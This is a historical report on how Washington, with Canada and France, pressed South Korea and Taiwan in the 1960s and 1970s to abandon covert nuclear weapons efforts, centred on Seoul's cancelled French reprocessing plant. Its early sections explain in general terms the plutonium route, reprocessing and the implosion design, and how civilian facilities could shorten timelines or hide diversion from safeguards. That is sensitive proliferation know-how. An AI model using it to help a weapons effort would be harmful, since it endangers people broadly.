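# US pressure on the covert nuclear weapons programs of South Korea and Taiwan

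## What did it take to build a bomb in secret, and why did South Korea and Taiwan try?

In the 1960s and 1970s South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for their defence, secretly worked towards the ability to make nuclear weapons. Washington found out and pressed them to stop, and neither built a bomb.

South Korea and Taiwan were both authoritarian states, and each faced a Communist rival that claimed its territory. General Park Chung-hee ruled South Korea from the early 1960s until his assassination in 1979. Taiwan, formally the Republic of China, was the refuge of Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had lost the Chinese mainland to the Communists in 1949. Much of the public record on the two programs comes from collections of declassified US documents that William Burr has edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

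### The plutonium route

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of a metal whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. The metal can be uranium enriched to contain a high share of the isotope uranium-235, or plutonium, which barely occurs in nature but forms in ordinary uranium-fuelled reactors. South Korea and Taiwan both put most of their effort into plutonium. In *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the international-relations scholars Hayes and Moon (2011) discuss a June 1978 CIA study whose analysts judged that South Korea could get bomb material more easily and quickly from used reactor fuel than by enriching uranium.

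Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, some of which absorbs neutrons in a reactor and turns into plutonium-239. Operators then remove the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive and contains the plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and waste. In the next step, reprocessing, technicians work by remote control behind thick shielding to cut up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. They convert the plutonium to metal and shape it into a ball. In the finished device, called an implosion weapon, a layer of high explosive surrounds the ball and squeezes it evenly from all sides to produce a runaway chain reaction. CIA analysts in 1978 thought the explosive system was the hardest part of the weapon to develop. That work requires a firing pad and bunker, very fast cameras and flash X-ray machines, but no plutonium, so a defence laboratory can do much of it and describe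 it as conventional explosives research.

Reactors and explosives laboratories have ordinary uses, so a government can acquire them without much explanation. Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, were rarer, and only a few firms sold them, mainly in France, West Germany and Belgium. In an April 1973 memorandum included in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999), State Department scientists wrote that a year at full power in Taiwan's new research reactor could yield enough plutonium for a test weapon, but only if Taiwan had somewhere to reprocess the fuel. Reprocessing was therefore the step for Washington to block, because it was indispensable and there were few sellers to persuade.

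The type of reactor mattered too. The CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975) reviewed the reactors Seoul had and those it was buying. South Korea had two small American research reactors, neither suitable for making bomb plutonium. It had also ordered two American power reactors, which ran on enriched uranium that the United States supplied. To get high-purity plutonium-239 from those, the operators would have had to change the fuel much more often than electricity production requires, and the fuel suppliers and inspectors would soon have noticed. The analysts worried instead about the CANDU, a Canadian reactor that burns natural uranium and uses heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow its neutrons. It can be refueled without shutting down, which makes it harder to detect the removal of lightly used fuel.

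The analysts also sketched a way for Seoul to escape inspection altogether. Canada would begin building a CANDU reactor in Korea in mid-1975, Korean engineers would start on a copy in 1979, and the copy would run by mid-1987. The Koreans would also need uranium, heavy water and a reprocessing plant, none of it under inspection. The capital cost would be almost $1 billion, though most of the equipment would also serve the electricity program. A smaller program, able to produce one or two weapons a year, would cost about $200 million up to the first test, spread over a decade. Seoul's annual defence budget was then about $1 billion, so the obstacle was technology rather than money, and the analysts did not expect a device in less than ten years. Delivery would be easy, since South Korea's American-made F-4D fighter-bombers could already reach any target in the North.

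Two months earlier, State Department officials had warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that South Korea could have weapons by 1980. The two estimates probably differ because they assume different methods. The earlier warning assumed that Seoul would break its promises and use material under inspection, while the ten-year figure appears beside a scenario in which South Korea built everything itself. This explanation is an inference, because deletions in the released text hide part of the reasoning. If it is right, it shows how much time a government could save by misusing civilian facilities.

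Civilian facilities also gave cover. Universities and institutes all over the world ran research reactors, and heavy-water research reactors make good bomb plutonium. Governments could easily defend a small reprocessing plant as a place to learn. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) records that when US diplomats objected in 1975 to the plant Seoul was buying from France, Korean nuclear officials called it a "training facility, not a production or pilot plant". Yet the facilities South Korea was exploring at the time could have separated enough plutonium for about one weapon a year, according to Hayes and Moon.

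### What the rules allowed

Most of this was legal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, under which inspectors count fuel and check records to detect any diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on their nuclear material. Neither safeguards nor the treaty forbids reprocessing. CIA analysts noted in 1978 that a government could therefore lawfully stockpile separated plutonium under inspection and break the rules only at the last stage, when it assembled a weapon. They added that US policy had even favoured the spread of reprocessing technology until 1974.

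South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, a step its intelligence service and defence ministry had earlier opposed. Canadian diplomats said Park agreed largely because Canada pressed him to in connection with the sale of a CANDU reactor. Burr thinks Park may have meant to prepare a weapon secretly while inside the treaty, by producing material and testing explosives, although making plutonium without IAEA inspectors noticing would have been hard. The final steps would have forced him to renounce the treaty publicly.

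An exchange in 1967 shows how far Washington had trusted safeguards. Taiwan was negotiating with the West German company Siemens for a heavy-water reactor, and a Taiwanese official assured the US embassy in Taipei that the purchase had nothing to do with weapons. The embassy did not believe him and recommended blocking the sale. The State Department replied that, regardless of the embassy's suspicion, the United States could not object in good faith if the contract included IAEA safeguards.

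India made that position difficult to hold. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device whose plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied with almost no safeguards. India called the explosion peaceful. Canada, embarrassed by its part, became a firm supporter of restrictions on reprocessing equipment. That autumn and winter American officials sounded out the Soviet Union, France, Britain, Canada, West Germany and Japan about common rules for exporters, and these talks produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France was reluctant at first. The exporters had no agreed rules for safeguarding sensitive sales until the autumn of 1975, so when Washington began to work against the Korean purchase, it could not point to any rule that France had broken.

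The Indian test also made American officials consider whether one country's bomb would lead others to build their own. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74* (1974), the intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and the Navy disagreed with their colleagues about Japan. They saw a strong chance that Japan would decide on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, and probably sooner if any other country acquired them first. On that view, a South Korean or Taiwanese bomb could have led Japan to seek its own sooner.

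### Seoul's reasons

Park had grounds to doubt that the Americans would fight for him. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul. Days later the North seized a US Navy ship, the Pueblo, and the United States spent a year negotiating over it. In 1969 North Korea attacked an American spy plane in international airspace, and President Richard Nixon prepared for massive retaliation but took no military action. Early in 1970 his administration decided to withdraw an Army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in South Korea. Park, whose own soldiers were fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam, objected strongly.

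The historian Se Young Jang, whose work Burr cites, calls the troop withdrawal a major catalyst of Park's decision. She argues that Park feared Washington would abandon South Korea if wider American interests required it. Hayes and Moon put more weight on Nixon's approach to China in 1971, made without consulting Seoul, though they also list the North Korean attacks, the discovery of infiltration tunnels under the border and the murder of Park's wife in 1974 by a pro-North Korean assassin. The order of importance is hard to settle without Park's papers. American advice added to these pressures. In February 1973, Kissinger told the South Korean foreign minister that his country should build up its own forces and rely on itself.

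The fall of Saigon in April 1975, which historians often cite as another motive, cannot have started South Korea's program. By then Park had already authorised work on a weapon design and his officials were negotiating with the French. The collapse may well have hardened his resolve, as Burr suggests.

South Korea's program grew in stages. President Syngman Rhee funded nuclear research in the late 1950s with a weapon as a distant goal, and cabinet-level officials discussed a weapons program as early as 1969. From 1972 one physicist, assisted by an explosives technician, worked on a bomb design at the Agency for Defense Development, the defence ministry's research arm. In December 1974 President Park Chung-hee authorised a proper design effort, and by 1975 the agency had separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads under the code name Project 890. The nuclear team had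 about fifty people, and by mid-1976 the missile team was five times as large. The CIA's analysts, whose account Hayes and Moon follow, thought the nuclear team suffered from quarrels and incompetence and made little progress.

Sources disagree about how far Park meant to go. The officials who warned Kissinger in November 1974 reported that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, though it would have been odd to tell journalists about a secret project. CIA analysts concluded in 1978 that in late 1974 he had decided only to acquire the capability, as a precaution whose risks seemed tolerable. The size and quality of the warhead team fit the CIA's account better, and the team could not have met the 1977 deadline. Also, no one in Seoul wrote a study of the arguments for and against having nuclear weapons. Some of Park's staff were encouraged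 that Israel kept receiving American military aid while many suspected it of building a bomb, and they expected Washington to tolerate a Korean capability eventually. Hayes and Moon, who oppose a South Korean bomb today, argue that Park wanted one mostly for political and symbolic reasons. The fear that the United States would abandon South Korea is better documented as a motive, though Park could have wanted a bomb both as a deterrent and as a bargaining chip.

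### Taipei's reasons

Taiwan first planned to build a bomb in response to China's first nuclear test, in October 1964. In the standard early account, a 1998 article, David Albright and Corey Gay found that the Nationalist leaders no longer believed American nuclear forces would deter an attack from the mainland. The Nationalists had been interested in nuclear weapons before the test. According to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, Washington turned down a request in 1958 to arm Nationalist forces with American nuclear weapons, and Chiang Kai-shek's son Chiang Ching-kuo later dated Taiwan's first weapons research to that year.

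In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with friends in the security bureaucracy, told the US embassy that Chiang Kai-shek was driving Taiwan's nuclear weapons effort. The main organisation was the Chungshan Institute, a military research centre. The vice-minister of defence, General T'ang Chun-po, considered the project impractical, but Chiang insisted. The military's scheme, the Hsin Chu program, would have cost about $140 million. It consisted of a heavy-water reactor, a heavy-water production plant and a plutonium separation plant, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, which drew on the recollections of Wu Ta-you, a scientist who advised Chiang.

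Wu opposed it. In his own account, in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's Nuclear Energy Policies*, he asked how the planners had calculated their costs and how they would train thousands of scientists and technicians in a few years. He apparently persuaded Chiang that the scheme was too expensive and would provoke a confrontation with the United States, and the Siemens purchase fell through.

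After the plan ended, the military pursued its goal piece by piece. The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) was officially civilian, but it shared a site and a security perimeter with the Chungshan Institute, about 43 kilometres southwest of Taipei, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which dates INER's founding to 1965. In 1969 Canada sold INER the Taiwan Research Reactor, a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor of the same model from which India would later get its plutonium. It started up in April 1973. The embassy reported that year that the Taiwanese treated the reactor as a military secret, that an admiral at the Chungshan Institute controlled it directly, and that people had begun to remark on its lack of a research program.

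Other purchases and construction fitted the same pattern. INER built a fuel plant with twice the capacity that the reactor needed, and Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974, according to the Taipei Times (1999), citing Albright and Gay. Taiwan also built a "hot lab", a small facility for separating plutonium. Victor Cheng, a senior official of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, told the Americans in 1973 that the lab would produce about 300 grams a year, but elsewhere he gave a figure of 15 grams. Either amount is far too little for a bomb but enough to teach people how to reprocess fuel.

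Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 came after most of these decisions, but it gave Taipei a new reason to persist. An American president was now seeking good relations with the government Taiwan feared and promising to reduce the US military presence on the island. In the summer of 1974 the United States removed its nuclear weapons from Taiwan. The opening to Beijing also gave Washington a reason to interfere, because a Taiwanese bomb would have damaged the new relationship and might have provoked an attack that the United States would have had to respond to.

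Later in 1972 the State Department therefore asked the US intelligence agencies for a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement, on what Taiwan was doing. The agencies finished it in November and concluded that Taiwan's "present intention" was to become able to build and test a nuclear device, according to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). The Canadian reactor could supply plutonium for two weapons a year. The agencies judged that Taiwan might be able to make a device by 1976, but more likely two or three years later. They thought it unlikely to have a weapon it could deliver before 1978.

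They doubted, however, that Taipei would go on to test or stockpile weapons. A bomb might provoke Beijing instead of deterring it, and it would alienate Japan and the United States, on which the island's security depended. Keeping the means to build a weapon later while not openly building one is now called hedging. Later assessments differed on how much Taipei's preparations revealed. In April 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau found no plans "at present" for systematic weapons development, but the department's scientists remarked that a lack of evidence proved little. In 1974 the CIA wrote that Taipei ran its program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device after about five years. None of these analysts claimed to have found a decision to build a bomb.

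Washington acted before it had proof. In November 1972 a West German diplomat disclosed that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with the German firm UHDE, and American ambassadors objected in Bonn and Taipei. Taiwanese officials had described the plant as small, but other information suggested that it could process fifty tonnes of fuel a year. In February 1973 UHDE backed out under pressure from the West German foreign ministry, and a day later Taiwan's foreign minister announced that his government had decided against the purchase. By October the Americans had learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies instead.

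### Missing records

The internal history of both programs is poorly documented. Burr warns that South Korean papers on Park's decisions may not exist, and no one has established what happened to his files after his death. Korean researchers have relied on interviews with former officials. The South Korean government has released some documents on the purchases from Canada and France, as FAS's *Nuclear Weapons News* noted. On Taiwan, Burr wrote in 1999 that the roles of Chiang Kai-shek and his son remained unclear and that the CIA was unlikely to release its most revealing files soon. Most evidence of what the two governments wanted therefore comes from American officials, who were guessing at the time, or from participants who spoke years later.

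The American record also has gaps, although some have closed. In 1999 Burr could not tell whether a US team of nuclear experts had visited Taiwan in 1973, but by 2007 he could publish cables from the visit. In 2017 he reported that some passages on nuclear matters were still classified in the record of an August 1975 meeting between Park and the US defence secretary. He also reported that the CIA's study of January 1975 was still entirely classified. The CIA had refused to declassify even the study's conclusions for the State Department's official history, but it released the study, with deletions, in October 2024.

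## How did Washington stop South Korea's reprocessing plant in 1975 and 1976?

South Korea had to buy its reprocessing plant abroad. In January 1972 its officials approached two American companies and Mitsubishi Oil of Japan, but American opposition ended those talks. In May the science minister turned to France's Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state agency that developed nuclear technology and oversaw its export. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces the deal through South Korean archives. The two countries exchanged a memorandum of understanding in October 1974, and on 12 April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with a French engineering firm, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN). Burr dates the basic agreement to before India's nuclear test of May 1974. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976.

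### From suspicion to policy

In July 1974 Philip Habib, the outgoing US ambassador in Seoul, reported a "visceral feeling" at the embassy that most senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. He had little evidence for this. Korean officials were acting more independently on defence and doubting American commitments more openly, and his staff had talked to some diplomats and read a newspaper editorial. The US mission to the IAEA soon provided firmer evidence, reporting that Korean experts were studying reprocessing technology in Western Europe with the aim of building a plant at home.

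Habib's successor, Richard Sneider, learned from the Canadian ambassador that the Koreans were "anxious" to buy a research reactor in addition to the two CANDU power reactors under negotiation. The Canadians were reluctant to sell one because Seoul might divert its plutonium to military use. Sneider suggested that Washington make sure Canada did not sell it, and according to Choi and Lee, Canada ended the research reactor talks at American request. This happened before the United States said anything to Seoul about the French plant.

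Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's chief aides, helped write the warning that Kissinger received in November 1974. It was an experiment, meant as a model for reports that would flag problems six to nine months before they became pressing. Lord and his co-authors recommended "early cooperation" with the other nuclear suppliers and some use of American "political leverage". Late that month a French diplomat confirmed to the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The embassy then gathered its evidence in a closely held cable and found a "strong presumption" that Seoul had decided to begin the first phases of a weapons program. Early in 1975 Richard Lawless, a CIA officer, wrote that "something is clearly afoot". The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part II* (2017) credits him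 with discovering the program.

In January 1975, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that South Korea could develop a nuclear weapon within ten years. The State Department acted on this judgement in March, telling the embassy in Seoul that it aimed to discourage the Korean effort and to "inhibit to the fullest possible extent" any bomb or delivery system. American officials would work with other suppliers to keep sensitive technology from South Korea, encourage the country to ratify the NPT and watch its nuclear facilities more closely.

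Sneider thought this too mild. He advised against "pussy-footing" and wanted a "direct, early, and firm" approach. The department chose to go more slowly. It would settle its legal rights over American-supplied fuel and talk to the Canadians and the French before telling Seoul what it thought of the plant. That order made sense because Washington had no export rule to invoke. Unless the other suppliers cooperated, Seoul could have ignored an American protest and bought what it wanted from them.

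### The treaty as Seoul's best argument

South Korea ratified the NPT in April, a goal of the March policy, but the United States probably deserves little credit. Jang found in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* that officials in Seoul had agreed to ratify by early March, before Washington applied any meaningful pressure. She concludes that Canada applied the decisive pressure, as Canadian diplomats said at the time. Choi and Lee say the two countries pressed Seoul together, but they too say that the condition attached to the Canadian sale moved the National Assembly, which had put off the treaty since 1968.

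South Korea's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complicated the American case against the plant. The treaty did not forbid reprocessing, and its Article IV protects members' access to peaceful nuclear technology. Later that year, State Department officials admitted that many people had expected joining the treaty to make such technology easier to get. Korean diplomats raised the point repeatedly, and the Americans never found a legal answer to it.

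### Fuel, money and two other suppliers

American officials read their nuclear cooperation agreement with South Korea as giving the United States a veto over the reprocessing of any used fuel from American-supplied reactors, and they asked Seoul to confirm this. Choi and Lee treat the restriction as plain from the 1956 agreement. Lodal and Elliott (1975), two members of Kissinger's National Security Council staff, were less sure. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, they called this reading "our tortured interpretation". Seoul accepted it anyway that summer. Canada was meanwhile insisting on a similar "mutual consent" clause for fuel from the reactors it supplied, so the two governments could forbid reprocessing of the fuel from every power reactor South Korea had on order. However, the vetoes would not stop the French from building the plant, and Seoul might later find fuel somewhere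 else.

At a meeting of the main nuclear exporters in London in June 1975, Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative on the IAEA's board, told the Americans that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". He said his government would not object if the Koreans cancelled, as long as they reimbursed the French company for its costs. Lodal and Elliott put those costs at about $4 million. They could find no acceptable way for Washington to cover the bill, because Congress would see a direct payment as buying off the French.

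Washington's strongest leverage was its financing for reactors. South Korea was building one American power reactor, Kori-1, and wanted to buy a second, Kori-2, from Westinghouse. The Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances American exports, was to support the sale with a $132 million loan and $117 million in credit guarantees. The bank's president, William Casey, had promised Congress that he would not sign until the administration said it was satisfied with the safeguards. On 24 June Thomas Rees, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, wrote to Casey that his main concern was whether South Korea would commit not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its exclusive control. Without that commitment, he wrote, the members would probably find it "most inadvisable" to go ahead.

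The letter helped the State Department because diplomats could now present the loss of the loan as something Congress would do regardless of what the administration wanted. A State Department memorandum of August 1975 by Habib, Vest and Lord, also titled *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, estimated that cancelling the plant would cost perhaps a few million dollars, with Canadian and American credits "massively dwarfing that amount".

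### Kissinger's choice

In June Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella. On 2 July Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll sent the White House a plan for the first direct approach to Seoul about the plant. The State and Defense departments, the CIA and the agencies for arms control and energy research had cleared it. Under the plan, Sneider would tell the Koreans that the plant could endanger American nuclear assistance, ask them not to proceed, and offer support for a reprocessing plant shared by several East Asian countries. The drafters had considered demanding that South Korea promise never to build a reprocessing plant of its own and threatening to oppose all further reactor sales, but they thought this unnecessary for the moment and possibly counterproductive.

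Lodal and Elliott had asked for a paper that set out the options, and complained that they had received an "advocacy memorandum" instead. On 24 July they wrote their own paper, which gave Kissinger a choice between continuing to press Seoul to cancel and relying on the NPT, IAEA inspections and the rules exporters were negotiating in London.

They gave serious reasons for the second course. Seoul had just joined the treaty and accepted the American and Canadian vetoes, and another demand might push it to the limit of what it would tolerate. France and West Germany were resisting strict rules on reprocessing, so Washington was about to impose much tougher terms on an ally than the exporters would accept among themselves. South Korea could wait for the new rules and then buy a plant from West Germany without breaking them. Refusing to trust safeguards and treaty promises in this case would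 also call into question the purpose of the London talks.

But some members of Congress regarded Korean promises as "paper assurances", and South Korea's neighbours would assume that a country with reactors and a reprocessing plant was working on a bomb. The two men worried most about Japan, because a Korean weapon could persuade it to build its own. They made no recommendation, but thought that pressure might not work for long, because Seoul's reasons for wanting a bomb would remain and it could find another supplier or eventually build a plant itself. They thought the State Department had avoided the basic problem, which was South Korea's wish for long-term nuclear guarantees "and our inability to provide them".

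Kissinger did not accept the July plan at first. Habib and colleagues guessed that he saw it as "undue pressure on an already uncertain ally". They tried again in August, arguing that the plant itself threatened the alliance because the American public and Congress would find it harder to support the defence of a country that was using assurances to hide its pursuit of nuclear weapons. They also had a deadline, because unless Washington acted, France would put a safeguards agreement for the plant before the IAEA just before the next exporters' meeting in September. This time Kissinger agreed.

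The July plan predicted that US pressure would slow South Korea's weapons program but not end it. If the approach succeeded, the United States would have "significantly complicated" South Korea's path to a bomb, but Park was expected to continue, "probably on a more covert and delayed basis".

### "Why single out Korea?"

Sneider began with Choe Hyung-sup, the minister of science and technology, who was surprised by the request. Officials at the Korean Atomic Energy Research Institute showed some resentment. They refused to accept anything less than the laboratory they had ordered and asked whether the United States could bar Korea from a legitimate part of the nuclear power business. They added that they had trained in America, spoke English rather than French, and would prefer to work closely with the Americans, who could then see for themselves that nobody was cheating.

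In a cable of 4 September, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing Plans* (US Department of State, 1975), Sneider wrote that the Korean reactions were "sufficiently disturbing" that he wanted new instructions before raising the matter with Park in person. Four days later the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, turned him down, repeating that the plant was only for study and saying that Korea could not cancel the contract without losing credibility with France. Sneider answered that Seoul was "now jeopardizing" the loan for Kori-2 and perhaps all future American support for its nuclear energy program.

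Lho's most effective argument was the comparison with Japan, which was buying a much larger reprocessing plant, also from France, and had not yet joined the NPT, whereas South Korea had. Sneider reported that this difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". He tried to show that American policy did not discriminate and described the help Seoul would receive if it cancelled its plant, but neither approach worked. He thought Washington might have to use "maximum leverage" in a direct confrontation with Park.

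The South Korean side of these exchanges came out much later. The Korea Times (2008) reports that on 25 September Sneider again demanded that Seoul give up the French plant, and that Washington offered to let it have the Canadian reactor in return. When the Koreans asked why other countries could own such plants, Sneider replied that Korea was divided, that the plant would affect the balance of power, and that Japan objected. The last claim seems inconsistent with the American record, in which a Japanese diplomat came to the State Department in November, after the story had reached the press, to ask what was going on and seemed surprised by the answer.

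American officials gave fuller answers in Washington. When a Korean official promised IAEA safeguards and access for American inspectors, Myron Kratzer, who was running the State Department's science bureau, replied that the quality of the safeguards was not the main concern. The United States objected to a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea. Inspectors can only report that a government has taken its plutonium, and the Americans knew of an internal Korean discussion that had already considered breaking the safeguards agreements.

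In October Ingersoll called in the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon. Hahm said that the plant was too small to make material for weapons. The Americans replied that if it ran for a year without interruption, it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough, according to Burr, for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm conceded that this was "devastating" and that if Washington insisted, Seoul might have to cancel. The Americans said that Japan's case was different because Tokyo had made its plans years earlier, when reprocessing looked more economical, and had a far bigger nuclear industry. They also said that a plant on the Korean peninsula was strategically different.

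Those points had some force, but the Americans withheld their strongest one because the intelligence behind it was too sensitive to use openly. They believed that South Korea had a weapons program, and they had no comparable evidence about Japan. They could only make general objections to reprocessing, which also applied to Japan, so the Koreans were right to find the distinction between the two countries unconvincing.

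On 23 October Lho formally answered that cancellation was "impossible" at this stage. When he raised Japan again, Sneider told him that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea, and that Washington had to consider how the Chinese, the Soviets and the North Koreans would react. Lho still expected the United States to find a way to go on working with Korea on nuclear energy, but Sneider had "serious doubts".

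### Raising the stakes

Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, told Kissinger on 18 November that Seoul appeared to think the Americans would eventually back down. They saw "an element of bluff" in the Korean position too. They worried more that the reactor threat might be becoming less effective. French industrialists and Korean officials had just exchanged visits to discuss the sale of two French reactors, and if South Korea could buy its power stations from France, losing American credits would matter much less.

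One of the options they laid out was for Washington to accept the plant with extra controls, including a right of access for Americans and limits on how much plutonium Korea could keep. The main precedent, an arrangement for the United States to inspect Israel's reactor at Dimona, was discouraging. The Israelis restricted the visits so much that the Americans gave them up rather than stay associated with the reactor. Seoul could also reject the controls later. A continued American military presence might deter it, but then the troops would have to stay indefinitely.

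Sneider, who had asked for firmness in the spring, now favoured a compromise. He wanted to ask Park to delay the plant for two or three years, and to hint that the United States understood Park's interest in an eventual nuclear weapons option. His colleagues in Washington rejected the idea because it would seem to condone a Korean bomb, against the spirit of American obligations under the NPT, and would invite blackmail whenever the United States considered withdrawing troops. They kept a five-year delay, without the hint, in reserve as a "face-saving way" for Park to retreat.

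The science bureau's more basic objection concerned legitimacy. Its officials thought that Park might not yet have decided to build a weapon and might only want the means to do so later, and they asked how far the United States could legitimately go in forcing an NPT member to abandon a small plant that was consistent with peaceful aims. The department's intelligence bureau replied that the plant was essential to any Korean weapon, whether Park wanted one immediately or only wanted to be ready. This was a better practical reason for stopping the plant than an answer about legitimacy, because it implied that a treaty member could lose a permitted technology over what its rulers might decide later.

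Habib and Lord recommended stronger pressure. Until then Sneider had mainly warned that Congress would refuse the loan. Under their plan, he would now say that the administration itself would withdraw its request for the $249 million if South Korea went ahead with the plant, that it would not permit reprocessing of American fuel, and that future nuclear cooperation between the two governments could suffer seriously. Canada would make a parallel appeal. American diplomats would formally tell the French that South Korea had a covert weapons program and ask them to keep delaying the contract.

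On 2 December, while travelling in China with President Gerald Ford, Kissinger approved an approach that would go first to the prime minister, and to Park only if that failed. Sneider saw the prime minister on 8 December. According to a US Department of State cable (1975), Habib, by then the assistant secretary for East Asia, visited Seoul, met Park and afterwards pressed Park's chief secretary, Kim Chong-yom, to have the contract cancelled. On 12 December the acting secretary of state raised it with Hahm in Washington.

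### Was the alliance at stake?

The reactor threat is well documented, but it is less clear whether Washington also threatened to stop defending South Korea. In November Habib and Lord ruled out "threats to our political and security relationship", breaking existing fuel contracts, and ending private American nuclear trade with Korea. Yet in the talking points they attached, they had the ambassador say that if Korea seemed able to separate plutonium on its own, this "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". American officials could call that a prediction, but Park already feared that the Americans would leave and may well have taken it as a threat.

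Kissinger's instructions of 19 December, in the US Department of State's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), went slightly further. He wrote that the question for Korea was whether it would risk its "mutuality of interest" with the United States as well as the offer of nuclear help. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, Sneider asked that same month whether Seoul was prepared to jeopardise its political and security partnership with Washington too. Neither statement specifies a consequence, such as the withdrawal of troops.

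The bluntest reported warning came in May 1976. According to Oberdorfer, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the South Korean defence minister that the United States would review the whole range of its relations with Seoul if it insisted on developing nuclear weapons. The French contract had been cancelled four months earlier, so the warning cannot have caused this. If Rumsfeld gave it, it concerned whatever weapons work was still going on.

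### The French delay

The Koreans had another reason to reconsider in December, because their supplier was stalling. Choi and Lee attribute the delay to a split in Paris. The CEA and the Gaullists, whose most prominent ally was Jacques Chirac, wanted to export nuclear technology for income and national independence. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with Washington, including American help with French missiles. Cancelling a signed contract himself would have caused a fight at home, so he put off the decision and asked Ford to get the Koreans to cancel. By December, Seoul had been refusing for months.

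The IAEA approved the safeguards agreement for the plant in September 1975. By October SGN had chosen its technicians and needed only the French government's permission to start. Permission still had not come when Joo Jae-yang, the deputy head of the Korean atomic institute, met SGN's representative in Japan from 10 to 12 December and asked why. Joo learned that the French president was withholding it because he doubted that Korea's purposes were purely peaceful. Seoul offered new assurances, but the delay continued.

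Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up when it became clear that France would not deliver. They link Giscard's firmness to progress on American military help, which French officials had requested again in October and November. They cite those requests and the French delay but no explicit bargain connecting them, so the link rests mainly on timing.

Their account is compatible with American pressure having been important. Sneider's meeting with the prime minister and Joo's meeting with SGN were within days of each other, so the dates don't show which mattered more. The two probably reinforced each other. In November Habib and Lord had feared that French reactors would free Seoul from its dependence on American credits. Once Giscard was unwilling to approve even a plant that Korea had already ordered, France looked like a much less reliable substitute, and the possible loss of $249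 million became more serious.

### A retreat without a public defeat

In mid-December a Korean vice-minister, Yi, asked Sneider for details of how far the United States would expand peaceful nuclear cooperation. Kissinger thought Seoul might be looking for a way out, or might be trying to draw the Americans into long technical talks while it merely "deferred" the plant. He told Sneider to see Park as soon as possible unless the Koreans agreed to cancel, and to avoid discussing future help in detail until they had promised to abandon the plant. But Sneider could offer senior Koreans something to save face if they needed it.

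Kissinger's suspicion had some basis. According to Choi and Lee, several historians think that well before January, Park's government had been willing to stop in return for concessions, and that it delayed to get more.

American officials had taken care to leave Park room to change course. He had decided to refuse, but he had stayed out of the talks and had not committed himself to the plant in public or to the Americans. The East Asia bureau wanted to approach the prime minister first, so that Park could reverse the decision without having been confronted. Officials in the politico-military bureau objected that this tactic had already failed twice and that Park would take another approach to his subordinates as a sign that Washington was not serious. Kissinger sided with the East Asia bureau, and Park was to be approached next. On 5 January 1976, Sneider argued in a US Department of State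 cable (1976) that the United States could still succeed without a "humiliating loss of face and prestige" for the president. By 14 January he was reporting progress, and the discussions had moved to the deputy prime minister.

Canada applied the final pressure. As late as November it had not directly asked Seoul to cancel, although it had obtained its veto over Canadian fuel and was delaying the reactor agreement. It then said explicitly that it could not sell the reactor without an assurance that South Korea would not build the reprocessing plant. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) quotes Seoul's assurance in January that "it is not pursuing acquisition of the reprocessing facility". The reactor sale went ahead the next day. The wording suited Park because it described the present without mentioning a reversal or American pressure. The Korea Times describes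 the import as indefinitely postponed, which is softer still. In private, Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister, Alan MacEachen, agreed that they had dealt the Korean plans a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

In return the Americans had offered to help South Korea develop a plant for making reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, to train more of its scientists and to widen its access to nuclear technology that was of little use for bombs. They had also offered to provide enrichment and reprocessing services outside the country and to support a Korean share in a regional plant. These offers could help Korea generate electricity without giving it separated plutonium. Kissinger told Sneider that France could still compete to sell Korea reactors and fuel plants, because he did not want the French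 to think that the United States was using the dispute to win business.

Korean and American officials met in February and June 1976 to discuss this help. Seoul obtained some additional assistance, according to Choi and Lee, but the two governments held no further talks on revising their nuclear cooperation agreement, and the American veto over reprocessing stayed in place.

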